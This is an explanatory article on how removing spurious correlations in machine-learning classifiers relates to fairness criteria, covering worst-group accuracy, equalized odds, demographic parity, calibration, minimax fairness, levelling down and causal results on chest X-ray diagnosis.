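# When removing a spurious correlation improves robustness but not fairness, or the reverse

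## Shortcuts tied to protected attributes, and how robustness and fairness are measured

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples to predict a label, such as a diagnosis or a hair colour. Training encourages it to use any feature that improves its predictions on those examples, including shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier should not rely on, because the correlation between the two fails elsewhere or is unwanted. Such a correlation is called spurious.

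Researchers have two reasons to remove a shortcut. A model that relies on one fails when conditions change, which is a robustness problem. If the shortcut is a person's sex or race, or is correlated with either, the model may also serve some people worse than others, which is a fairness problem. Removing the shortcut sometimes fixes both problems. But robustness can also improve while the differences between groups persist or grow, and those differences can shrink without anyone being better off.

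### The blond-hair task

The usual example comes from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled for hair colour, gender and many other things. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) used it to test robustness. A network has to decide from the photograph whether the person's hair is blond, and gender is the attribute that can mislead it. *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, still treats the task as a standard benchmark. The hair label (blond or not) and gender together divide the photographs into four label-by-attribute groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes.

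| Group | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

Blond men make up less than 1% of the training data, in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. These two percentages are base rates, meaning the share of positive labels (here, "blond") within each protected group. A protected group consists of people who share a value of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age because of which people should not be wrongly disadvantaged. Protected attributes vary by country. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, US law generally prohibits discrimination by race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin or age in areas such as employment, housing and lending, but has no rule against discrimination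 by caste.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error over the training data. With base rates this far apart, gender is very useful for reducing that error. A rule that labelled every man's hair dark, without looking at the hair, would be right for about 97.7% of the men in the test set. When Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network with ERM, it labelled 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of the blond men. It mislabelled 106 of the 180 photographs of blond men. Because the whole test set has 19,962 photographs, those mistakes lower average accuracy by only about half a percentage point, and someone who looked only at the average would hardly notice them.

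The network's accuracy on the training photographs was at least 99.9% in every group, so it did not fail on blond men because it had been unable to fit the ones it had seen. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, suggest that large networks memorize the rare examples individually and use the shortcut for the rest. They tested this on artificial data in which one set of features carried the label and another carried the attribute. Larger models did worse on the minority groups, but this stopped when the attribute's features were replaced with noise. Such data is much simpler than photographs of faces. Memorization also cannot fully explain the failure on CelebA, because ordinary training reached only 37.8% accuracy on the worst group even with a penalty strong enough to keep the network from fitting every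 training photograph.

Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of robustness to a spurious correlation, is the lowest accuracy over the label-by-attribute groups. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted one and A for the attribute:

worst-group accuracy = min over y and a of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a)

Worst-group accuracy takes the minimum because nobody knows which mixture of people a model will meet in use. Overall accuracy on future photographs is the average of the four group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the photographs, so it cannot fall below the lowest of the four. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on overall accuracy for every possible mixture, provided that photographs within each group keep looking as they did before. On CelebA, it substitutes for testing on a different mixture, since blond men are about as rare in the test set as in the training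 set and the link between gender and hair colour holds in both.

### What the fairness criteria require

Fairness criteria compare protected groups with each other. Below, R is a model's score, between 0 and 1, before it is converted into a yes-or-no prediction.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity protects each group's share of the benefits of a positive prediction, such as loans or interviews. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to it. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, it rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. A perfect hair classifier would label 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of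 the men in the CelebA test set blond, so it would violate demographic parity by about 18 percentage points while scoring 100% on worst-group accuracy.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates across groups, and for y = 0, equal false-positive rates. People with the same true label then face the same chance of error regardless of group. The 41.1% for blond men is a true-positive rate, so equalized odds would require the rate for blond women to match it. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true-positive rates. Equalized odds is called separation when it applies to the whole score R rather than to a single yes-or-no prediction.

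Calibration by group concerns what a score means:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

Calibration within groups ensures that a score stands for the same risk whichever group a person belongs to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with equal scores differently if they belong to different groups.

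For each of these criteria, the fairness gap is the difference between protected groups in the rate that the criterion requires to be equal. There is no single gap, and closing one can open another. Kleinberg and his co-authors discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of being arrested again. Its critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Both can be true, and a few lines of algebra show why. Take one group with base rate b, and let s₁ be the average score of its positive members and s₀ that of its negative members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

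b·s₁ + (1 − b)·s₀ = b, and therefore b·(1 − s₁) = (1 − b)·s₀

If both groups have the same s₁ and s₀, they must also have the same base rate b, unless prediction is perfect (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0). So when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score must have different averages in the two groups for positive members, negative members, or both.

The conflict is about the scores. A model's final yes-or-no predictions can have equal error rates across groups even when its scores are calibrated by group, as the blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains. But ordinary training is not neutral between the criteria. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, 2019) found that it tends towards calibration by group while violating both separation and demographic parity.

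Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. Statistics on past predictions can't establish whether this holds, because it depends on what else about the person would have changed along with the attribute. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations calling for different judgements of fairness can produce identical statistics on labels, predictions and attributes. Telling these situations apart requires assumptions about what causes what, which researchers usually draw as causal graphs.

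### Three situations that look alike in the data

A protected attribute and a label can be correlated for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

In the hair task, the protected attribute is the shortcut. Gender predicts the label, but the label describes only the hair, so a model that classified the hair well could ignore gender without losing accuracy. This is the clearest case and perhaps the least consequential. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, remark that researchers call the link spurious because it involves gender, although relying on it is unlikely to do much representational harm.

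In other cases the shortcut is a feature that is more common in one protected group, such as a treatment device visible on an X-ray. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia model, trained on chest X-rays from several American hospitals, that had learned to detect a metal token technicians place at the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the frequency of pneumonia differed between hospitals. The token itself has nothing to do with sex or race, so it becomes a fairness problem only if the hospitals serve different populations. In that case, the model might still use the token even after all information about race had been removed from it.

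Many diseases are more common in older people, for reasons unrelated to how the data was collected. Age is therefore useful for diagnosis, and removing it from a diagnostic model may make predictions worse for everyone. Even a perfectly accurate model would fail demographic parity, because it would diagnose these diseases more often in older people.

A correlation can be real and generalize well but still be unwanted. Bell and Wang note that online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive than other comments. This pattern is stable, but a toxicity filter that relies on it will flag harmless comments because they contain the word "gay".

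### Two research traditions

Work on robustness began with the problem of using a model under conditions that differ from those it was trained in. The textbook example is a classifier that recognizes cows by the pasture around them and mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. That mistake wrongs nobody, and robustness methods do not depend on whether a mistake wrongs anyone. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues ran the same experiment on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background in Waterbirds plays the same role as gender in the CelebA hair-color task. Ordinary training on Waterbirds gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

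Work on fairness started from non-discrimination. Hardt and colleagues open with decisions covered by anti-discrimination law, in fields like credit, employment and education, and cite two White House reports on discrimination by automated systems. They also discuss a criterion that other researchers had modelled on the "80% rule" from the legal literature, under which one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least four-fifths of the other's. This tradition starts from the protected attribute, which matters because of who the people are, and treats as secondary whether the attribute's link with the label would hold at another hospital.

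Research on shortcuts addresses both robustness and fairness. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded the objections to the correlations in each. In 126 papers, the objection was that the correlation would not generalize, and in 80, that it was harmful (a paper could give several reasons). Only 12 used the causal definition a statistician would expect.

They also share datasets. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), a paper on bias in image datasets, uses the CelebA photographs with a different label, "attractive", which annotators gave to 68% of the women and 28% of the men in its training set. Robustness researchers have also taken up toxicity detection. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the spurious attribute is a single yes-or-no variable that records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities,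 including female, Black, Muslim and LGBT. That is enough to compute a worst-group accuracy, but not to tell whether the filter treats comments about Muslims worse than comments about Christians, which a fairness researcher would want to know first.

Given the same predictions on the same data, robustness papers report worst-group accuracy and fairness papers report violations of demographic parity or equalized odds. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, attributes this division to communities that work largely in isolation. Shared terms can also mislead. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, measure "accuracy disparity" by subtracting average accuracy from worst-group accuracy, which gives −53.7 points for the hair classifier but does not compare men with women. *Does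 Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) suggests that worst-group accuracy can serve as a measure of fairness. That is reasonable if fairness means a decent minimum for everyone, but much less so if it means equal treatment, because the worst group's accuracy doesn't show how much better the other groups do.

Rebalancing the training photographs, training with group DRO (which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss), and removing gender from the network's internal representation can each raise or lower worst-group accuracy. Each can also widen or narrow any of the fairness gaps.

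## How worst-group accuracy and fairness gaps constrain each other

Worst-group accuracy and the equalized-odds gap both depend on the same four numbers, the error rates of the four label-by-attribute groups. Write e(y, a) for the share of people with true label y and attribute value a whom a model mislabels:

e(y, a) = P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y, A = a)

A true-positive rate is 1 minus the error rate among people with a positive label, so equalized odds amounts to e(1, 0) = e(1, 1) and e(0, 0) = e(0, 1). Worst-group accuracy, W, and the equalized-odds gap, G, which is the larger of the two differences, are then:

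W = 1 − max over y and a of e(y, a)

G = max over y of |e(y, 0) − e(y, 1)|

### Equalized odds

All four error rates lie between 0 and 1 − W. Two numbers in that range cannot differ by more than 1 − W, so

G ≤ 1 − W

A model with a worst-group accuracy of 95% has an equalized-odds gap of at most 5 percentage points, even if no one tried to make it fair. The bound is looser when worst-group accuracy is lower. The ordinary CelebA hair classifier, for example, was 41.1% accurate on blond men, so its gap could have been as large as 58.9 points.

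The converse fails. Suppose a hospital can choose between two models that diagnose a disease.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on sick women | 30% | 20% |
| Errors on sick men | 30% | 5% |
| Errors on healthy women | 30% | 10% |
| Errors on healthy men | 30% | 5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0 points | 15 points |

Switching from model A to model B makes the hospital's predictions more robust but less equal. Model B makes fewer mistakes in all four groups, so it is hard to see why a patient of either sex would prefer A. However, a hospital that looked only at equalized odds would pick A.

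A gap of zero is compatible with any worst-group accuracy. A model that classifies everyone as healthy has the same error rates for women and men, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. One network trained on CelebA came close to this, with almost no gap and a very low worst-group accuracy. Every combination of worst-group accuracy W and gap G with W + G ≤ 1 is arithmetically possible, since one group can have an error rate of 1 − W and the other group with the same label an error rate of 1 − W − G. If a new training method raises worst-group accuracy from 41% to 80%, the largest possible gap falls from 59 points to 20. The actual gap may have narrowed or widened within that limit, so it has to be measured.

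### Demographic parity

Demographic parity limits worst-group accuracy whenever base rates differ. Let b₁ and b₀ be the two base rates, with b₁ > b₀, and let D = b₁ − b₀. Let ε = 1 − W be the largest of the four error rates.

In the group with the higher base rate, the model must recognize at least a share 1 − ε of the positive members, so its rate of positive predictions is at least b₁(1 − ε). In the other group, the model can give positive predictions to all the positive members and to at most a share ε of the negative ones, so the rate is at most b₀ + (1 − b₀)ε. The two rates can be equal only if

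b₁(1 − ε) ≤ b₀ + (1 − b₀)ε

Collecting the terms in ε gives D ≤ ε(1 + D), and therefore

W ≤ 1 / (1 + D)

Suppose a lender's applicants come from two groups with base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, where a positive label means that the applicant would repay. D is 0.4, so the cap is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. To reach that worst-group accuracy under demographic parity, the lender has to turn away some applicants who would repay in the first group and accept some who would not in the second. Out of 100 applicants from the first group, it accepts only 43 of the 60 who would repay. Out of 100 from the second, it accepts all 20 who would repay and another 23 who would not. Hardt and colleagues warned that demographic parity permits this kind of lending.

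Allowing some disparity raises the cap only slowly. If the lender allows a demographic-parity gap of g, the same algebra gives W ≤ (1 + g)/(1 + D), so a 10-point allowance raises the cap from 0.71 to 0.79. For CelebA hair colour, where test-set base rates differ by about 18 points, exact parity caps worst-group accuracy at about 85%. For the CelebA label "attractive", D is again 0.4 and the cap is 71%. Because the hair labels are mostly factual, the cap is a reason to drop demographic parity there. The "attractive" labels are opinions, and someone who distrusts them may not mind a model that disagrees with 29% of them in the worst group.

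Requiring both demographic parity and equalized odds is much more restrictive than requiring either alone. If both groups have true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, a group with base rate b has a positive-prediction rate of f + b(t − f). With unequal base rates, these rates match only if t = f. The model then gives positive predictions just as often to people with negative labels as to people with positive ones, so its worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

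### Calibration by group

Unequal base rates also put calibration by group in conflict with equalized odds, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Suppose that, with the lender's base rates, applicants who would repay get an average score of 0.8 in both groups. Calibration then requires that applicants who would not repay average 0.30 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. If much better data raises the average for good applicants to 0.98, the other two averages fall to 0.03 and 0.005. Better prediction shrinks the difference between groups, much as higher worst-group accuracy lowers the ceiling on the equalized-odds gap. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to calibration by group, and to equal averages in both groups for positive members and for negative members, only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

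Calibration by group also does not guarantee any minimum worst-group accuracy. A lender could score each applicant using only the base rate of their group. These scores would be perfectly calibrated by group, even though they rely entirely on the shortcut. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone in the first group gets a loan and nobody in the second does, so worst-group accuracy is 0% and the equalized-odds gap is 100 points.

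### Gaps that disappear when groups ignore the label

Many fairness comparisons divide people by attribute alone, comparing a model's accuracy for women with its accuracy for men. The accuracy for women is an average of the accuracies for sick and healthy women, weighted by the base rate, so the model can be equally accurate for women and men even if it misses more sick women and wrongly flags more healthy men.

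Suppose half the women and half the men a model diagnoses are sick. The model misses 40% of the sick women and wrongly diagnoses 40% of the healthy men as sick, but makes no other mistakes. Accuracy is 80% for both women and men, so the accuracy gap is zero. The equalized-odds gap is 40 points, and worst-group accuracy over the four label-by-attribute groups is 60%. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) likewise point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that equally accurate diagnosis can leave one group undertreated and the other overtreated.

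Papers on worst-off groups do not always define groups the same way. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for enforcing fairness criteria, has a setting that maximizes the lowest accuracy across groups such as ethnicities or genders, and contrasts it with methods whose groups combine those attributes with the label. "Worst-group accuracy" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers. For a given classifier and dataset, it is never lower over attribute groups than over label-by-attribute groups.

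### Raising the worst group as a form of fairness

So far, fairness has meant equality between groups. Another view is that a model is fair if it performs as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Machine-learning researchers call this minimax fairness because it minimizes the maximum group loss.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat predictive accuracy as a resource to distribute. They apply the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which the best arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as it can be. They also had a practical reason, which is that people whom a speech recognizer keeps misunderstanding tend to stop using it and then contribute no data to the next version. In one simulated example, two groups started with 1,000 users each and a model that served both well. Users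 left in proportion to the errors they met, and each round of retraining minimized average loss. Small random differences grew, and after 500 rounds one group had almost vanished from the data. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that minimizing the worst loss over all populations sufficiently close to the observed one limits the loss of every group, even when nobody knows who belongs to which. The method requires a guess at how small the smallest group might be.

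In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) added a condition they call "no unnecessary harm". A model meets it if no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. They choose the model with the smallest worst-group loss among those that meet this condition.

They also proved that requiring equal losses cannot give any group a lower loss than it has under the minimax model. Let m be the minimax model's worst-group loss, which is the smallest that any available model can achieve, and suppose some model gives every group the same loss r. That model's worst-group loss is r, so r is at least m. Under the minimax model, no group's loss exceeds m, and therefore none exceeds r.

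The proof assumes that the labels are trustworthy. It applies to models with the same loss in every group, so it does not carry over unchanged to equalized odds, which lets error rates differ between sick and healthy people as long as each rate is the same for women and men. A model that satisfies equalized odds might do better than the minimax model on healthy patients by doing worse on sick ones.

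Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, compared the two goals on real data. On COMPAS arrest records from Broward County, Florida, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model had an error rate of about 32.5% in its worst group and as low as 29.5% in others. When they required equal error rates instead, every group's error rate was between 38% and 39%, so even the worst-served group did worse. Equality required only that the other groups' error rates rise to 32.5%, so some of the increase came from the simple linear classifiers in the experiment, which apparently could not get worse for some groups without getting worse for all. The comparison also measured errors on the same records used to fit the models. The result was closer to what the theory predicts on Seoul bicycle-hire data, with the four seasons as groups, where requiring equality raised the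 errors for autumn and winter and did not change those for spring and summer.

The usefulness of minimax fairness depends on which errors it counts. Diana and colleagues note that a model can bring every group's false-positive rate to zero by never making a positive prediction. Worst-group accuracy over label-by-attribute groups rules out this solution, because such a model misclassifies everyone with a positive label.

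### When one group is harder to predict

A minimax model often ends up with nearly equal errors across groups. As long as training can reduce the worst group's loss by giving up some accuracy on other groups, it continues until another group's loss is just as high. The losses stay unequal if the worst group's loss reaches its minimum before that point.

Martinez and colleagues split each group's loss into two parts. The first is the loss that would remain under the best possible predictor for that group, because people with identical features can still have different labels. The second depends on how far the shared model departs from that predictor, and it is the only part that training can reduce. Suppose the best attainable error rate is 20% for women and 5% for men, and a shared model achieves 20% and 8%. No model can lower the worst error rate further, so the shared model satisfies minimax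 fairness despite a gap of 12 points. Closing that gap would require raising the error rate for men to 20%.

That 20% is fixed only for the available features and kinds of model. If doctors recorded women's symptoms less carefully than men's, better records might lower it, but a minimax solution computed from the existing records would not show this.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object to comparing raw losses at all when some groups are harder to predict. They propose to measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives. For a model f and a group g, let R be the average loss, f₀ a simple baseline such as predicting the average for everyone, and f_g* the best model for that group alone. Relative improvement is

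ρ_g(f) = [R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)] / [R_g(f₀) − R_g(f_g*)]

A value of 0 means the group does no better than under the baseline, and 1 means it does as well as it would under a model built for it alone. Training then maximizes the smallest ρ. In the example, if the baseline error rate is 50% for both sexes, a model with error rates of 26% for women and 14% for men gives each group 80% of its possible improvement. Under this criterion, the groups are equally well served, although their error rates differ by 12 points.

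Han and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts income from age in North Dakota, where age is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. One existing method, minimax regret, minimizes the largest gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss that group could have had. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, leaving white workers worse off than under the baseline. Maximizing the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%. With two groups, this solution matches the one Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for bargaining between two parties. It never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is among the available models.

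Such differences in predictability seem to be common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by race or sex in American census data, and in 73% of them the possible improvement for one group was more than 1.25 times that for the other. These models used only a single feature, however, and richer models might show smaller differences. Relative improvement also measures each group against its own best attainable loss, so a group with poor data has a target that is easy to reach. Han and colleagues recommend their criterion where groups differ a lot in predictability, but do not claim that it is always the right one.

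### Levelling down and the egalitarian reply

Levelling down means closing a fairness gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that much of fair machine learning does this by default. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses a larger share of future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its operators can first reclassify some Black patients from low risk to high risk, starting with the system's least confident predictions. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and eventually there are too many to continue. If a gap remains, the operators can still close it by reclassifying white patients as low risk, which leaves more white patients undiagnosed without benefiting any Black patients.

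Common methods tend to take that second step because groups can be equal at any level. Demographic parity, for example, holds if a model gives positive predictions to everyone, to nobody, or to the same share of each group. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Changing uncertain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy least. Raising the worse-served group alone to the other group's level would mean overriding predictions that are more likely to be right, so the most accurate solution usually moves the two groups towards each other.

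Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard example code of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census income data. Under each of three criteria, the figure rose for one sex and fell for the other. They concede that this does not establish levelling down, since the loss to one group might have been necessary for the gain to the other. They cite stronger evidence from Zietlow and colleagues, who found in 2022 that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed gaps in true-positive rates by lowering the average true-positive rate of every group.

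Strict egalitarians accept levelling down because they hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it benefits nobody. Few people defend this view as the whole of justice. Most egalitarians are pluralists who value both equality and welfare, so they can say that levelling down improves a situation in one respect but makes it worse overall. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen argue that the principle of equality, properly understood, itself favours equality at a higher level over equality at a lower one.

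A more practical reply is that one group's advantage can harm those who lack it. When people compete for places or funding, removing that advantage helps the rest. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for cases such as American college athletics, where men's programmes have long received more money than a college could afford to give everyone. They deny that it applies to cancer screening, because missing a tumour in one patient does not help find one in another.

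Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2023) divide the cases in a similar way in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark for medical imaging. They consider gaps between groups important for allocating intensive-care beds, and the accuracy of the worst-served group a better guide for diagnosis. The division is reasonable but less clear when screening capacity is limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves mention health authorities that can screen only a fixed share of the population. Each false alarm in one group then uses up a scan that someone in the other group might have needed.

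Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality constraints with minimum rates, such as a true-positive rate that every group must reach. This is close to requiring a minimum worst-group accuracy. Levelling down cannot help a model meet such a requirement, because lowering one group's accuracy does not raise another's.

### Fairness fixes in an early warning system

Many colleges buy early warning systems to predict which new students are unlikely to finish their programme, so that advisors can contact them. Vendors generally keep the model closed, so a college that finds the predictions unfair can do little except adjust them afterwards. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They had no access to the vendor's model, so they trained one of the same general type and treated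 it as closed. The exact rates may differ from the real system's.

A positive prediction in this study is a prediction that the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no advisor will contact. The table gives the results for women and men before adjustment and under two of the methods. The last two columns can be calculated from the other four.

| | True-positive rate, women | True-positive rate, men | False-positive rate, women | False-positive rate, men | Equalized-odds gap | Worst-group accuracy |
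|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 96.6% | 93.1% | 56.1% | 40.6% | 15.5 points | 43.9% |
| Bias scores | 99.8% | 99.5% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 10.3 points | 16.3% |
| Equal prediction rates | 59.3% | 63.5% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 4.2 points | 59.3% |

The bias-score method flips selected predictions until true-positive rates differ by no more than 5 points between gender categories. It met that limit and also narrowed the equalized-odds gap between women and men. But afterward the model missed 83.7% of the struggling women and 73.4% of the struggling men, and worst-group accuracy fell by more than half. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for such results, in which the fairness figures on a college's dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

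Women and men were within the 5-point limit from the start. The "unknown gender" category, with 42 students in the test data and a true-positive rate of 66.7%, fell outside it. That small category was probably why the method changed 4,842 predictions.

The other method in the table sets a separate cut-off for each group so that about half of its members get a positive prediction. McConvey and colleagues criticize it for equalizing harm rather than benefit, but it did well on both measures in the table. The gap shrank and worst-group accuracy rose by 15 points, because the model overlooked far fewer struggling students. However, it now marked about 40% of successful students as at risk, and overall accuracy, calculated from the published rates, fell from about 84% to 68%. The college would have had to contact half its new students, but its advisors could manage only between 8% and 25%.

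Demographic parity itself required little of this loss. The published rates imply that about 78% of the women and 69% of the men succeed, and with base rates that close, exact parity allows worst-group accuracy of up to about 92%. Much of the loss came from setting the common rate at 50% in a college where roughly three-quarters of students succeed.

Two of the six methods widened a gap because they treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One of the two methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, defining the disadvantaged group as the one with fewer positive predictions. The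 method that had changed 706 predictions now changed none. The other narrowed the gap in positive predictions from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the share of struggling domestic students whom the model missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%.

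## When the label causes the features, robustness and equalized odds coincide

The bounds relating worst-group accuracy to fairness gaps follow from arithmetic on error rates, so they hold for any data. Robustness and fairness are more closely connected when the label causes the features, as a disease causes its signs on an X-ray. Diagnosing the disease from the X-ray means inferring a cause from its effect, which researchers call an anti-causal task. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, proved that in such tasks a model that satisfies separation is also robust, in the sense that its average loss stays the same when the link between label and attribute changes.

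### The causal graph of a chest X-ray

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Makar and D'Amour's example is the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. Write Y for pneumonia, A for sex, X for the X-ray and X* for the signs of pneumonia in it. The graph is

Y → X* → X ← A

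Pneumonia (Y) affects the image only through its signs (X*), and sex (A) affects the image in other ways. Pneumonia and sex may also be correlated although neither causes the other, for example if one of the hospitals that supplied the data treated mostly women and had more pneumonia cases. The graph implies that the signs are independent of sex both among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it.

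The graph also separates what should stay the same at the next hospital from what may change. Pneumonia should look the same on an X-ray there, but the share of women among pneumonia patients may be different. Makar and D'Amour therefore consider every test distribution of the form

P_t(X, X*, Y, A) = P(Y) · P_t(A | Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, A)

The distributions in this family differ from the training data only in P_t(A | Y), the mix of women and men among the sick and among the healthy, which can take any value. The share of patients with pneumonia is fixed. A model is risk-invariant if its average loss is the same on every distribution in the family.

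The accuracy of a rule that diagnoses every woman and no man can be far from invariant. If 90% of sick patients are women and 90% of healthy patients are men, the rule is right 90% of the time. If both shares fall to 10%, it is right 10% of the time.

### Separation implies risk invariance

Let L(y, a) be a model's average loss on people with label y and attribute a. Its average loss on a test distribution t is

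L_t = Σ_y P(Y = y) · [P_t(A = 0 | Y = y) · L(y, 0) + P_t(A = 1 | Y = y) · L(y, 1)]

None of the four group losses depends on t, because the distributions differ only in how many people each group contains. Under separation, sick women and sick men have the same distribution of scores, so L(1, 0) = L(1, 1). Likewise, L(0, 0) = L(0, 1) for healthy patients. Each bracket is then a weighted average of two equal numbers, so the weights make no difference and L_t is constant.

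The fairness guarantee carries over to new populations for the same reason. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the training data still does when only the base rates within groups change.

This stability costs accuracy on the training distribution, where sex really does help to predict pneumonia. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use the same kind of graph and derive how much an ideally trained ordinary model relies on the shortcut:

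log-odds of the ordinary model = log-odds given the signs alone + λ(a)

λ(a) = log [P(A = a | Y = 1) / P(A = a | Y = 0)]

With the 90% skew, λ is log 9 for women and −log 9 for men, so the model gives a woman 81 times the odds of pneumonia that it gives a man with identical signs. Suppose 30% of all patients have pneumonia and an X-ray is uninformative. The ordinary model's estimate is 79% for a woman and 5% for a man. Both estimates are correct for the training population but badly wrong for a population where the link is reversed.

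Matton and colleagues tested such a reversal on six language models that they had fine-tuned to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In training, 95% of the biographies in one occupation described women and 95% in the other described men. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the link between gender and occupation was reversed in the test data, the average AUROC was 0.271. It rose to 0.930 when they had each biography rewritten for both genders and averaged the predictions, weighting each version by the probability the model assigned to its text. Fine-tuning on balanced data gave 0.938.

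### The best risk-invariant model

Many models are risk-invariant, and some are useless. For example, a model that predicts a 30% chance of pneumonia for every patient has the same loss on every distribution in the family and satisfies both separation and demographic parity, but with a cut-off of 50% it never diagnoses pneumonia.

The risk-invariant model with the lowest loss is the one that predicts from the signs alone:

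f*(X) = P(Y = 1 | X*)

Makar, Packer and colleagues proved this in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) by considering the distribution in which pneumonia and sex are independent. Sex contains no information about pneumonia there, so no model can have a lower loss than f*. The relation between the signs and the disease is the same throughout the family, so f* has the same loss on every distribution in it. Any other risk-invariant model also has a single loss across the family, and since that loss cannot be lower than f*'s on the uncorrelated distribution, it cannot be lower on any other.

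Makar and D'Amour added that f* satisfies separation, because the signs are independent of sex once the diagnosis is known. A developer who wants the best risk-invariant model therefore gives up nothing by also requiring separation.

Demographic parity is different. Let m₁ be the average score f* gives to sick patients and m₀ the average it gives to healthy ones. These averages are the same for women and men, so in a group with base rate b the average score is b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀. The difference between two groups is

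(b₁ − b₀) · (m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model's average score is the same for sick and healthy patients. In the example with the 90% skew, 79% of the women and 5% of the men have pneumonia. If f* gives sick patients an average score of 0.58 and healthy ones 0.18, the average score is 0.50 for women and 0.20 for men. So the best risk-invariant model violates demographic parity by 30 points, although sex plays no part in its predictions.

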